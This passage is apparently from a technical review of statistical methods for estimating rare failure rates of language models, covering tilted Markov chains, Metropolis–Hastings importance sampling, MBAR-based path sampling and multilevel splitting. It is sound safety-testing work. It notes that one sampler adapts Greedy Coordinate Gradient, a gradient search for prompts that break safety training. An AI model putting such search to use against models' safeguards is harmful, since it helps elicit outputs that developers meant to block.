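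Drawing more programs per request reduces the sticking but makes each step require more computation. *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo for intractable target distributions* (2018) notes this trade-off for these methods in general.

### How much information 250 short chains contain

Neither the team's appendices nor the toolkit's documentation gives an acceptance rate or an autocorrelation for the chains. The team reports a diversity measure, Self-BLEU, which scores how much texts overlap. They use it to compare the programs that models wrote before and after the system prompt changed, so it doesn't show how far the requests moved.

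Without this information, only a range can be given for the ESS. Each chain forms a group of 32 related requests, so the design effect is 1 + 31ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between verdicts from the same chain. The table gives the ESS for one tested model, using one fresh verdict per request. The half-width is for the chain's average, taken as 42.5%, not for the failure rate among users.

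| Average correlation ρ within a chain | Design effect | ESS of 8,000 requests | 95% half-width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 6,107 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 1,951 | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | 13.4 | 597 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 25.8 | 310 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 32 | 250 | 6.1 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 leaves the ESS just short of the 6,146 that the relative-standard-deviation rule requires at ε = 0.05. The earlier example, in which each state's influence shrinks by 10% per step, implies a correlation of about 0.4. Real verdicts could be less correlated than that, because the tested model's responses to the same request vary.

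The chains are too short for batch means, but a tester can get the standard error from the spread of the 250 chain averages if the seeds are independent. The researchers chose the 25 weaknesses deliberately, so a tester who wants a rate for exactly those 25 should calculate the spread among the ten chains for each weakness and combine the results. Otherwise, differences between weaknesses would count as sampling error.

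If each chain stays near its seed however long it runs, lengthening the chains can raise the ESS only to the same limit as drawing more responses to a fixed set of prompts. With a lasting correlation of 0.3, the ESS is 777 at 32 steps per chain and cannot exceed about 833.

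## Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling: rare outputs of small transformers

SecureForge's chains can't easily yield a failure rate for users, because nobody knows how likely each coding request is or how often the rephraser would make each rewrite in reverse. Wu and Hilton chose a setting in which the tester knows both. Their reference distributions draw each token independently, so the probability of a k-token prompt x is a product of known probabilities, D(x) = D₁(x₁) × … × Dₖ(xₖ). The tested models are small transformers. A model fails if it ranks one particular unwanted token first, which takes a single run to check.

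Besides the hexadecimal strings, the eight distributions include random capital letters after "He screamed:" and mixtures of English words, Spanish tokens or fragments of Python code. The prompts are 21 to 34 tokens long.

### Replacing one token at a time

The chain targets the tilted distribution given earlier, π(x) ∝ D(x) exp(s(x)/T), where s(x) is the unwanted token's score, or logit. Wu and Hilton call the method Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS).

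1. Choose a position i in the prompt at random.
2. Compute the gradient of s at that position. For every token v in the vocabulary, this gives a linear estimate g_v(x) of what v would contribute to the score there.
3. Draw a replacement token v with probability proportional to Dᵢ(v) exp(g_v(x)/T).
4. Run the model on the new prompt x′, then accept or reject x′ with the Metropolis–Hastings probability.

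Wu and Hilton adapted the gradient step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that uses gradients to search for a prompt that breaks a model's safety training. A sampler also needs the probability of the reverse move, so step 4 requires the gradient at x′ as well as the score. Let N(x) be the sum of Dᵢ(v) exp(g_v(x)/T) over the vocabulary. The factors of Dᵢ cancel, and the acceptance ratio becomes

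exp( [s(x′) − s(x) + g_old(x′) − g_new(x)] / T ) · N(x)/N(x′),

where "new" is the proposed token and "old" is the one it replaces. If the score were exactly linear in the token at position i, the gradient would be the same at both prompts and the whole expression would equal 1. The sampler would then accept every proposal, and each step would redraw one token from its exact distribution under π given the others. Rejections therefore come from the gap between the model and its linear approximation.

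For each unwanted token, the method runs 32 independent walks, each starting from a prompt drawn from D. Each walk discards 1,024 burn-in steps and records the next 2,048, for a total of 65,536 samples across the walks. With a 33-token prompt, a walk proposes a change at each position only about 60 times while recording.

### Reweighting by the score

Let Z = E_D[exp(s(x)/T)], so that π(x) = D(x) exp(s(x)/T)/Z. To turn an average under π into one under D, the tester has to weight each prompt by D(x)/π(x) = Z·w(x), where w(x) = exp(−s(x)/T). Applying this to the verdict J gives

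θ = Z · E_π[wJ],

and applying it to the constant 1 gives 1 = Z · E_π[w]. Dividing one equation by the other removes Z:

θ = E_π[wJ] / E_π[w].

The estimate θ̂ is the sum of the weights at failing steps divided by the sum of all the weights. Statisticians call this self-normalised importance sampling.

The last line of the pseudocode for MHIS (Algorithm 2 in the paper) inverts the importance weight. It multiplies each failure by exp(+s/T)/Z, which is π/D, when the derivation requires Z·exp(−s/T), which is D/π. The line before it estimates Z correctly. The error would be easy to notice in practice. If v = D/π, the true rate is E_π[vJ] and the pseudocode estimates E_π[J/v]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the two is at least the square of the chain's failure share. If the true rate is 10⁻⁶ and the chain spends 10% of its time at failures, the pseudocode therefore gives a "probability"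 of at least 10,000. The error is probably confined to the pseudocode, because the formula in the text is right. The first version of the paper, which Wu and Hilton released in October 2024, has the same correct formula and no pseudocode for MHIS.

### Results on the benchmark

Wu and Hilton tested models with one, two and four layers. For each model and distribution they picked 256 unwanted tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. (The hexadecimal distribution had only 159 such tokens for the two-layer model and 135 for the four-layer model.) They estimated the true probabilities from 2³² random prompts, about 4.3 billion. MHIS exceeded the standard budget of 2¹⁶ model calls by half because of its burn-in. They compared it with three other methods:

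- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) tilts each token position separately, so it can draw independent prompts without a chain.
- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the model's internal activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them in every possible pair. It doesn't need to find a failing prompt.
- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a bell-shaped curve to the gap between the unwanted token's score and the highest score.

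The loss for each estimate was θ/θ̂ − ln(θ/θ̂) − 1. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, one ten times too low costs 6.7, and an estimate of zero costs infinity. These are the average losses over the eight distributions:

| Model | Best constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
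| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

The "best constant" gives the same estimate for every token and performs roughly as well as direct sampling could on this budget. Wu and Hilton suggest that MHIS overtakes ITGIS on the larger models because those models are harder to approximate with linear functions. The loss varied widely between types of prompt. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for prompts that pair letters with words in a fixed pattern ("A for American R for Return") but 2.30 for CamelCase Python tokens, where the best constant scored 2.49. Their squared errors on a log scale imply that a typical MHIS estimate for the four-layer model was wrong by a factor of about 5, compared with about 14 for the best constant.

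These losses are for corrected estimates, not the sampler's raw output. The methods often returned zero, which, as ARC explains, would have made the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, so that a zero became b, and chose a, b and c separately for each method and distribution to minimise the loss. They scored each token with constants fitted to the other tokens, so its own true probability didn't influence its score. But the fit still needs the true probabilities of a couple of hundred similar tokens, which someone testing a new model for rare failures doesn't have. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the raw estimates contain information about the true probabilities than that a tester could rely on any one estimate.

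The reference probabilities are also estimates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, calculate that a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 2³² samples, so its reference value has a relative standard error of about 48%. At 10⁻⁷ the error falls to 4.8%. Even for the rarest tokens, this noise is small compared with the methods' errors.

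### The standard error of a ratio

A tester with a real model would need an error bar that comes from the run itself. Let w̄ be the average weight in the run. Then

θ̂ − θ = (1/n) Σ wᵢ(Jᵢ − θ) / w̄.

In a long run w̄ is close to E_π[w], so the error is approximately the average of

hᵢ = wᵢ(Jᵢ − θ) / E_π[w],

which has mean zero under π. This is the delta method, which replaces a function of averages by its linear approximation. If the draws are independent, the variance of θ̂ is the variance of h divided by n. *Large Language Bayes* (2025) gives this formula, and *A principled stopping rule for importance sampling* (2021) derives it from a central limit theorem for the numerator and denominator together.

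For a chain, the theorem for the pair of averages has to include covariances between steps, as in the vector version that *A General Framework for Importance Sampling with Markov Random Walks* (2023) uses. Let Σ₁₁ and Σ₂₂ be the long-run variances of wJ and w, and Σ₁₂ their long-run covariance. The variance of θ̂ is then about

(Σ₁₁ − 2θΣ₁₂ + θ²Σ₂₂) / (n · E_π[w]²),

which equals Var(h)·τ_h/n, where τ_h is the autocorrelation time of h. The tester doesn't have to estimate the three terms separately. It is enough to compute hᵢ at every step, with θ̂ and w̄ in place of the unknown values, and apply batch means to the resulting series.

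### Why neither effective sample size is enough

Testers often use two simpler measures instead. The ESS of the failure verdicts, n divided by their autocorrelation time, does not account for the weights. The weight-based ESS, (Σw)²/Σw², does not depend on the verdicts or the order of the samples. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* derives the weight-based formula by equating the delta-method variance with that of direct sampling. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) lists the approximations in this derivation. The derivation assumes independent draws and, at one step, treats Z as known even though the estimator has to estimate it.

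An example with three kinds of prompt shows how far these measures can stray from the truth. Their probabilities are:

| Kind of prompt | Under D | Under π | Weight (scaled to average 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passes | 95% | 10% | 9.5 |
| Near misses, which score highly but pass | 4.9% | 40% | 0.1225 |
| Failures | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 |

At each step, the chain has a 1% chance of drawing its next prompt afresh from π. Otherwise an ordinary prompt leads to another ordinary prompt, and a high-scoring prompt leads to another high-scoring one, which is a near miss four times out of nine and a failure five times out of nine. The chain therefore alternates quickly between near misses and failures but moves slowly between high-scoring and ordinary prompts. The autocorrelation time is 23 for the verdicts and 181 for h. After 100,000 steps, different calculations give these 95% half-widths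 for the failure rate of 0.1%:

| Calculation | Half-width (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Independent draws from π, Z known | 0.0006 |
| Independent draws from π, Z estimated | 0.0021 |
| The same, enlarged for the verdicts' autocorrelation time | 0.0099 |
| **Chain, using the autocorrelation time of h (correct)** | **0.028** |
| Weight-based ESS of 11,073 in the binomial formula | 0.059 |
| Verdict ESS of 4,348 in the binomial formula | 0.094 |

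Uneven weights multiply the variance by 11, because the ordinary prompts supply 95% of the denominator from only 10% of the steps. Correlation between steps multiplies it by another 181. The chain records about 50,000 failures but visits the ordinary prompts only about 90 separate times, and the length of those visits determines most of the error.

Both simple measures overstate the uncertainty here because they ignore tilting, which makes each failure contribute a small, predictable amount. The interval in the third row is nearly three times too narrow, even though it looks like a reasonable compromise. Direct sampling of 100,000 prompts would have a half-width of 0.020 percentage points, so the chain isn't worth running in this example, but it would be for a much rarer failure. If the chain kept the same shares and the same speed at a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, its half-width would still be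 about 28% of the rate, while 100,000 direct samples would probably contain no failures.

### How strongly to tilt

The example also shows why a chain full of failures need not give a good estimate. Suppose the score is normally distributed under D with standard deviation σ, and the model fails whenever the score passes a threshold. The tilt then moves the average score up by σ/T standard deviations. For a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, the delta method gives these requirements:

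| Shift σ/T | Share of failures under π | Weight-based ESS as a share of n | Independent draws for ±25% of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 100% | 61 million |
| 1 | 0.009% | 37% | 731,000 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 1.8% | 28,000 |
| 3 | 4% | 0.012% | 500,000 |

Raising the shift from 2 to 3 makes failures 13 times as common in the chain, but the tester needs 18 times as many draws. At a shift of 3, nearly all the variance comes from the denominator, where rare low-scoring prompts have very large weights. The table also shows that a high weight-based ESS doesn't by itself mean the failure-rate estimate is precise, since a tester can always get an ESS of 100% of the number of draws by not tilting at all.

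*Structured Neural SDEs for Functional Calibration* (2026) describes the same problem for simulated random paths. Paths that missed the rare event could carry large weights, which entered only the denominator and made the self-normalised estimate markedly worse. The paper solved this by not dividing by the sum of the weights, which is possible when the tester can compute D/π exactly, but MHIS has to estimate Z. Wu and Hilton report that how they estimated Z made little difference because most of the error came from other steps. This suggests that their tilts were fairly mild or that their walks had trouble finding failures.

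Wu and Hilton chose T from nine values between 0.2 and 5, using 100 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. This is sensible because direct sampling can measure these probabilities, but rarer failures need a stronger tilt. In the normal model, the best shift is about 1.8 for a rate of 10⁻⁴ and 2.7 for a rate of 10⁻⁹, and using 1.8 for the rarer failure would multiply the variance by about 20. Wu and Hilton expected tuning on more and rarer tokens to improve the results moderately.

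### Screening proposals with delayed acceptance

Every MHIS proposal requires a full run of the model and a gradient calculation, even if the sampler then rejects it. Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, in *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, tried to avoid some of this computation with delayed acceptance, a two-stage version of Metropolis–Hastings. Sherlock, Thiery and Golightly (2015), in *Efficiency of delayed acceptance random walk Metropolis algorithms*, describe the general method, which needs an approximation πₐ to the target that is fast to compute.

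1. Propose x′ and apply the usual accept-or-reject test with πₐ in place of π. If x′ fails, record the current prompt again and start the next step.
2. If x′ passes, compute π(x′) and accept with probability min{ 1, π(x′) πₐ(x) / [ π(x) πₐ(x′) ] }.

The second test keeps the chain's stationary distribution exactly equal to the target, however poor the approximation. We can treat proposing a move and passing the first test as a single combined proposal. The first test balances moves in the two directions under πₐ, so the ratio of reverse to forward probabilities for the combined proposal is πₐ(x)/πₐ(x′). Substituting this ratio into the ordinary Metropolis–Hastings acceptance formula gives step 2.

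Two tests in a row never accept more often than the single exact test, so the chain moves less per step and its autocorrelation time τ_h generally rises. Cao and colleagues used a light gradient-based check for the first stage, which cut the runtime on the one-layer model by 16.4%. The sampler can therefore take about 20% more steps in the same time, but it yields more effective samples in that time only if τ_h rises by less than that percentage. The two samplers had comparable mean squared error, the measure of accuracy used. If it was computed on the raw probabilities, though, the most common tokens would dominate it, and an estimate of zero for a token with probability 10⁻⁹ would add almost nothing to the error.

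On GPT-2, a larger model, both samplers' estimates were far from the true values. Cao and colleagues suspect that the estimates came out too low because, at probabilities around 10⁻⁹ with 2¹⁶ model calls, effective sample sizes are tiny and the chain rarely visits the failing region. This explanation is plausible but untested. Counting separate visits to failing prompts would check it more directly than either kind of ESS.

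### Estimates of zero

Parulekar and Liu repeated Wu and Hilton's benchmark in 2026 without the fitted correction. The raw estimates from MHIS and ITGIS were often zero for the rarest tokens, so they designed a loss that stays finite at zero. With the roughly symmetric form of this loss, MHIS averaged between 380 and 456, depending on the model, and QLD between 47 and 67, which reverses Wu and Hilton's ranking of the two methods. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which splits the problem into stages in activation space, scored between 17 and 51.

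Some of the gap comes from how the loss function scores estimates of zero. When the true probability is 10⁻⁷, an estimate of zero has a loss of about 330, whereas a tenfold error in either direction has a loss of about 3. The loss for a zero estimate depends on a constant that Parulekar and Liu had to choose, and the losses of MHIS and ITGIS fall steeply as that constant grows. The averages therefore mostly show that MHIS often returned zero, and are weak evidence of how accurate it was when it didn't. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved QLD's results.

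Wu and Hilton had anticipated the problem. An importance sampler has to find a failing prompt, which can be impossible in practice even when the probability of failure is easy to work out. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but treating the hash as random gives its probability.

The delta method gives no warning in such cases because its standard error is also zero, as it is in an unweighted run without failures. An upper limit on θ would require upper limits on both the chain's share of failures and the weight of a failing prompt. A run with no failures cannot provide either limit without further assumptions.

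A run that finds failures in only a few walks is easier to diagnose. With 32 independent walks, the tester can compute the standard error from the spread of the walk averages of h. If one walk supplies all the failures and the denominators are similar, the relative standard error is about 100%. If eight walks contribute equally, it is about 31%. Parulekar and Liu measured a median time of about two minutes per MHIS estimate on the two-layer model, so a tester who gets an estimate of zero, or finds failures in only one of 32 walks, has time to run many more. More walks won't help if the burn-in is too short for any of them to reach the failing region.

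## Transition path sampling: rare completions of a story model

Dorman and colleagues use a response chain to estimate θ(x) for one fixed prompt, so they don't have to search for failing prompts as Wu and Hilton do. They tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters trained on simple children's stories.

### Cutting and regenerating a completion

Transition path sampling began as a way to sample the paths of physical systems. Let s(y) be a score for the completion y, and let b set the strength of the tilt. The target is

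π_b(y) = M(y | x) · exp( b·s(y) ) / Z(b),

where Z(b) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A positive b favours high scores, a negative b favours low ones, and b = 0 gives the model itself. Each step of the chain works as follows.

1. Choose a random position in the current completion y and delete everything after it.
2. Let the model write a new ending, which gives y′.
3. Move to y′ with probability min{ 1, exp( b[s(y′) − s(y)] ) }. Otherwise record y again.

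The model's probabilities don't appear in step 3 because the model also makes the proposals. The two completions share their opening, so M(y′ | x)/M(y | x) is the ratio of the probabilities of their endings. The proposal terms contain the inverse ratio, so the two cancel. In an example from Dorman and colleagues' July 2026 talk, the score would fall from 2.26 to 0.91. The stated acceptance probability of 0.87 corresponds to b = 0.1, since exp(−0.1 × 1.35) ≈ 0.87.

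A tester therefore needs only an interface that can continue a partly written response, not access to the model's weights or token probabilities. If responses vary in length, the ratio in step 3 also needs a factor of old length over new length. Without it, the chain would oversample responses in proportion to their length. Dorman and colleagues avoid this bias by making every completion 100 tokens long.

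The start of a completion changes much less often than the end. Few cuts fall near the start, and those that do discard most of the text that produced the high score, so the chain usually rejects the result. In the pseudocode, the cut always leaves at least the first token in place, so a chain never changes it. This probably does little harm here, because the prompt breaks off partway through "rhinoceros" and the first token nearly always completes the word. In a safety test, the first token may largely decide whether the model refuses, so the sampler should be able to replace the whole response.

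### One estimate from many tilts

A weak tilt produces few rare completions, and a strong one gives little information about how common ordinary completions are. Dorman and colleagues therefore use a series of tilts and combine all the samples with the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR). *Statistically optimal analysis of samples from multiple equilibrium states* (Shirts and Chodera, 2008) introduced MBAR for simulations in physics and chemistry.

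Shirts (2017), in *Reweighting from the mixture distribution*, gives a simple derivation. Put all N samples into one pool, of which Nⱼ come from the tilt bⱼ. A sample picked at random from the pool has the distribution Σ (Nⱼ/N) π_bⱼ(y), and importance weighting corrects from this mixture to the model. The factor M(y | x) cancels, which leaves the weight

w(y) = 1 / Σⱼ [ (Nⱼ/N) · exp( bⱼ s(y) ) / Z(bⱼ) ].

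The estimated failure rate is the average of w(y)J(y) over the pool. The constants Z(bⱼ) are unknown, but each must equal the pool's average of w(y) exp(bⱼ s(y)). This gives one equation per tilt, and software solves them together, with Z(0) = 1. (Dorman and colleagues print the shares as 1/Nⱼ instead of Nⱼ/N. This is probably a slip in the text, since they used standard MBAR software.)

Suppose that scores of 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 99%, 0.99% and 0.01% under the model, and that a tilt multiplies a completion's relative probability by 100 for each point. Among 5,000 direct completions, a tester would expect an average of 0.5 with a score of 2. Adding 5,000 tilted completions raises the expected number to about 1,680, and each of these has a weight of about 0.0006. Their total weight is 1, and dividing it by the 10,000 completions gives 0.01%.

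Including direct samples also limits the weights. Since Z(0) = 1, no weight can exceed N/N₀, where N₀ is the number of direct samples. Weights from a single strongly tilted chain have no such limit. Dorman and colleagues added 200,000 direct completions to a pool of about seven million, so their largest possible weight is about 35.

MBAR works only if neighbouring tilts overlap, because otherwise the data can't determine the ratio of their constants. Dorman and colleagues estimated the probability of finding a sample typical of one tilt among the samples of the next. They used a minimum of 0.03, which all neighbouring pairs met.

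Dinner, Thiede and colleagues (2017), in *Stratification as a general variance reduction method for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, explain why splitting the problem up can help. They studied a closely related method that runs separate chains in overlapping regions. For a broad class of distributions, the computation needed to estimate, to a fixed relative precision, the probability of exceeding a threshold M grows exponentially with M for an ordinary chain, but only polynomially for their stratified method.

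MBAR makes the best use of the data when the samples are independent. It still converges to the right answer when they are correlated. Some versions replace each Nⱼ with that tilt's effective sample size, though Dinner and colleagues found that this made little difference in their experiments. Correlation matters more for the error bars. In *Understanding the Sources of Error in MBAR through Asymptotic Analysis*, Li, Van Koten and colleagues (2022) point out that earlier formulas assumed independent samples and so understate the error. Their central limit theorem for MBAR divides the total variance among the chains, which could help a tester decide which tilts to run longer.

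### The TinyStories experiment

Dorman and colleagues studied two scores, the log-probability of the completion and its automated readability index. The index rises with average word and sentence length. A value of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six and 14 to a university student, so a high value is a kind of failure for a model meant to write for small children.

For each score, one set of chains moved through ten increasingly strong tilts towards high values, and another set did the same towards low values. Each chain spent 40,000 steps at each tilt, the first 10% of them as burn-in, and started the next tilt where it had left off. The reported total of 400,000 samples per tilt implies ten chains in each direction. A step regenerates about 50 tokens on average, so the chains used about 400 million tokens per score. The comparison was about 4.2 million direct completions, which used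 roughly as many tokens.

Direct sampling on this budget gives little information about events rarer than about one in a million. According to the talk, the combined chains gave estimates down to 10⁻¹⁴, which Dorman and colleagues describe as a 10⁸-fold improvement. That figure compares the number of samples in the chains, which they round to 10⁶, with the 10¹⁴ direct samples needed to expect one such event, so it doesn't measure precision. The intervals also support a large gain, since in the tails they were much narrower, relative to the estimate, than Wilson intervals from direct sampling. The method also estimated rarer events than direct sampling could for the other prompts tried, with one exception for low readability scores.

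### Intervals from resampling whole chains

The 96% intervals come from a bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by resampling the data. Dorman and colleagues drew whole chains at random, with replacement, until they had as many as in the original run, then repeated the entire analysis on the new set. They did this 100 times and took roughly the middle 96% of the estimates as the interval.

Resampling whole chains is a good choice because it keeps all the correlation within a chain, including the correlation between tilts that comes from starting each tilt where the last ended. But ten chains provide only ten observations. Even if the chain averages were normally distributed and unbiased, a 96% bootstrap interval would contain the true value only about 92% of the time. Tail estimates are probably more skewed than this assumes. If one chain supplied every sample in some part of the tail,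 35% of the bootstrap sets would leave that chain out, and the interval would stretch down towards zero. The wide interval would be a useful warning, but it would not appear if all ten chains had missed that part of the tail.

The bootstrap also can't detect a bias that all the chains share. To look for one, Dorman and colleagues recomputed their estimates from the first half of the steps at each tilt. In the tails, some of these estimates differed from the full-run value by nearly their whole size, and the differences were about equal to the interval's half-width or slightly smaller. They conclude that the tail estimates probably have the right order of magnitude but could change substantially with longer runs.

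If the two halves of a run were independent and unbiased, the half-run and full-run estimates would still differ by chance, by about 40% of the half-width on average. Differences close to a full half-width throughout the tail would therefore suggest a real bias. Doubling the run removes about half of any bias caused by the starting point, so the remaining bias is about as large as the change. An interval whose centre is off by its own half-width contains the true value only about half the time. Dorman and colleagues reasonably suggest using further computation to lengthen the chains, since adding more chains reduces only the variance.

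### What a Gelman–Rubin cutoff of 1.1 requires

Before combining the tilts, Dorman and colleagues discarded every tilt whose Gelman–Rubin statistic was 1.1 or more. This popular diagnostic compares several chains with the same target. Let L be the number of steps kept from each chain, W the average variance of the scores within a chain, and V the variance of the chain averages. Their formula is

GR = (L−1)/L + V/W.

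If the chains have converged and are much longer than the autocorrelation time, W is close to the variance λ² of the score under the target, and V is close to λ²τ/L. Substituting these gives

GR ≈ 1 + τ/L = 1 + 1/(ESS per chain).

A value below 1.1 therefore means roughly ten effective samples per chain. With 36,000 steps kept at each tilt, τ could be as high as 3,600.

The usual statistic, R̂, is the square root of this quantity. Roy, whose review Dorman and colleagues cite, gives the formula without the root. In *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic*, Vats and Knudson (2018) derived R̂ ≈ √(1 + m/ESS), where m is the number of chains and ESS is the total across them. A cutoff of R̂ = 1.1 therefore requires only about five effective samples per chain, which they call much too low. That cutoff was still the most common, used in 43 of 100 papers they sampled from 2017. The table shows approximate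 cutoffs for ten chains.

| ESS per chain | Total ESS | Cutoff without the root | Cutoff with the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 500 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 615 | 6,146 | 1.0016 | 1.0008 |

The last row is the ESS that the relative-standard-deviation rule requires at ε = 0.05. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend a cutoff of 1.01 for their improved R̂ and a total ESS above 400.

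The statistic is noisy because V is the variance of only ten numbers. A rough calculation suggests that a tilt with five effective samples per chain would pass Dorman and colleagues' test about one time in ten. Vats and Knudson reduce this noise by replacing V with a batch-means estimate, which uses many batches from each chain.

### Why passing the test doesn't make a tail probability precise

MBAR's estimate depends on the average scores because the slope of ln Z(b) is the average score under the tilt b, so errors in those averages add up along the series of tilts. Suppose the scores are normally distributed under the model, each tilt raises the average by one standard deviation, and every tilt has 100 effective samples. Eight tilts then reach completions with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, and by a rough calculation, the 95% interval for that probability extends a factor of about two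 in each direction. That is useful for an event this rare, but much less precise than the ±10% or ±25% considered earlier for stopping rules.

Even this assumes that the tail mixes as fast as the average score. Vats and Knudson note that the link to ESS holds only for the quantity used to calculate the statistic. Vehtari and colleagues warn that a diagnostic for the mean gives little information about rare events. They simulated sets of four chains in which one chain had only a third of the variance of the others, as if it had failed to explore the tails. The traditional R̂ stayed well under 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions. For tail probabilities, they recommend calculating the ESS from an indicator that is 1 when a sample falls in the tail and 0 otherwise. In a safety test, the indicator would be the judge's verdict.

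In the readability experiment, Dorman and colleagues capped the index at 15, which they found improved the sampling. They also report that strongly tilted chains often got stuck in repetitive text. Chains stuck in different texts that score above 15 would have the same capped score, so the statistic would not detect that they differ.

### Discarding tilts that fail

Leaving out a tilt doesn't by itself make MBAR wrong if the remaining tilts still overlap. But the strongest tilts are the most likely to fail, and they supply most of the samples in the tail.

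Whether a tilt passes also depends on what the chains found. Suppose nine of ten chains have the same average score and the tenth has found a higher-scoring region, so that its average is d within-chain standard deviations above the others. The variance of the ten averages is then 0.1d² in units of W, which makes GR about 1 + 0.1d². The tilt fails once d reaches 1, and the analysis discards all ten chains, including the one that found the region. If no chain had found the region, the tilt would have passed. The filter could therefore bias a failure rate downwards when failures are hard to find.

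Dorman and colleagues reduce the problem by reapplying the filter in every bootstrap set, so their intervals reflect some of the uncertainty about which tilts pass. A tester could also report the estimate with and without the failing tilts. If the two disagree, running those tilts for longer is the better remedy. Dorman and colleagues suggest automating this by sampling each tilt until the statistic falls below the cutoff, but that would turn the statistic into a noisy stopping rule. In one of Roy's examples, the statistic for four chains fell below a cutoff of 1.1 within 100 steps, when the standard error of the estimated mean was still about 11% of the true value.

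### Graded scores and safety judges

Both scores in the experiment take many values. Dorman and colleagues advise against tilting by a yes/no label, such as "safe" or "unsafe", because every passing completion then gets the same score and nothing guides the chain toward a failure. Suppose a failure has a probability of 10⁻⁸. The chain accepts every move from one pass to another, so it keeps moving among ordinary completions until a new ending happens to fail. If new endings fail about as often as whole completions do, this takes about 100 million steps. A strong tilt keeps the chain at a failure once it has found one but doesn't help it find one.

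Most safety judges return a yes/no verdict, so a tester needs a second, graded score to guide the chain. Dorman and colleagues suggest counting words that tend to appear in unsafe text, or using a reward model (a model trained to rate responses). Another option is a classifier's internal score. Its log-odds would probably work better than its probability, because clearly safe responses all have probabilities near zero and so give the chain little guidance. Two responses rated 0.0001% and 0.1% likely to be unsafe differ by only 0.001 in probability but by 6.9 in log-odds.

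The guiding score can differ from the judge's verdict because, in the MBAR estimate, the weight w(y) depends only on the guiding score and the verdict J(y) enters separately. A tester can therefore steer the sampling with a fast, crude score and apply a slower, more accurate judge only to the recorded completions. In a long enough run, a poor guiding score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

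In a run of realistic length, a poor guide can still cause the tester to miss failures. Suppose the true failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁸ and the guide gives high scores to only half of the failures, perhaps because the rest are in a language its word list doesn't cover. The tilt makes the high-scoring failures common in the pool, but the others remain about as rare as in direct sampling, and seven million samples would probably contain none of them. The tester would report a rate of about 10⁻⁸, possibly with a narrow interval. Running the chains again with a different guide could reveal the missed failures.

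A guide can also lead the chain to text that scores highly for the wrong reason. Many of the completions with extreme readability scores were not difficult prose. In one, the model repeated the same two letters dozens of times, which the index treats as a very long word. A separate judge would correctly mark such text as a pass, but the chain would have used steps there that it could have used to sample real failures. Dorman and colleagues list a safety score on a larger model as future work, so it is not yet known how often this would happen with a safety classifier.

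## Multilevel splitting and importance sampling: estimates without one long chain

A tilted chain has to move back and forth between ordinary and failing cases many times before its reweighted average is precise. Multilevel splitting starts with a population of ordinary samples and only has to move them one way, towards failure, which it does in stages.

Let s be a score that rises as a case gets closer to failure, and let L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K be thresholds, where a score of L_K or more counts as a failure. Then

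θ = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

The factors can be fairly large even when θ is tiny. Six factors of 0.1, for example, give 10⁻⁶. In the adaptive version, the software chooses the thresholds as it goes:

1. Draw N independent prompts from the reference distribution D and score the model's responses.
2. Set the next threshold so that the top 10% of the scores pass, and record a factor of 0.1.
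3. Discard the other prompts and copy the survivors until there are N again.
4. Move the copies with short Metropolis–Hastings runs whose target is D restricted to prompts above the threshold. These runs reject any move that falls below it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until at least 10% of the population fails. The last factor is the share that fails.

With N = 1,000 and six levels, this takes 5,500 model calls: 1,000 for the first population and 900 for each of the other five, since the 100 survivors already have scores. If the prompts at a level were independent, each factor would have a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. (The software fixes the factor at 0.1, so the error is in the position of the threshold instead, but its size is about the same.) Relative variances of independent factors approximately add, which gives 0.054 for the product, or a relative standard error of 23%.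 Direct sampling would need 18.5 million prompts to match that.

The copies are not independent, however. Each of the 100 survivors starts a run of ten states, so the new population consists of 100 groups of related prompts. If the correlation between verdicts on the next threshold shrinks by 20% per step, the variance formula for a ten-step chain multiplies the variance of each factor after the first by 5.4, and the relative standard error of the product rises to 50%. If the runs rejected every move, the number of distinct prompts would fall from 1,000 to 100, then to 10, then to 1.

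Even the 50% leaves out some correlation, because every prompt descends from a prompt at the level before. If the survivors at one level all come from a single cluster of failures, the later levels will probably explore only that cluster. An ESS calculated within one level can't detect this. Repeating the whole procedure from fresh draws and measuring the spread of the estimates is safer, although the spread won't reveal a cluster that every run misses.

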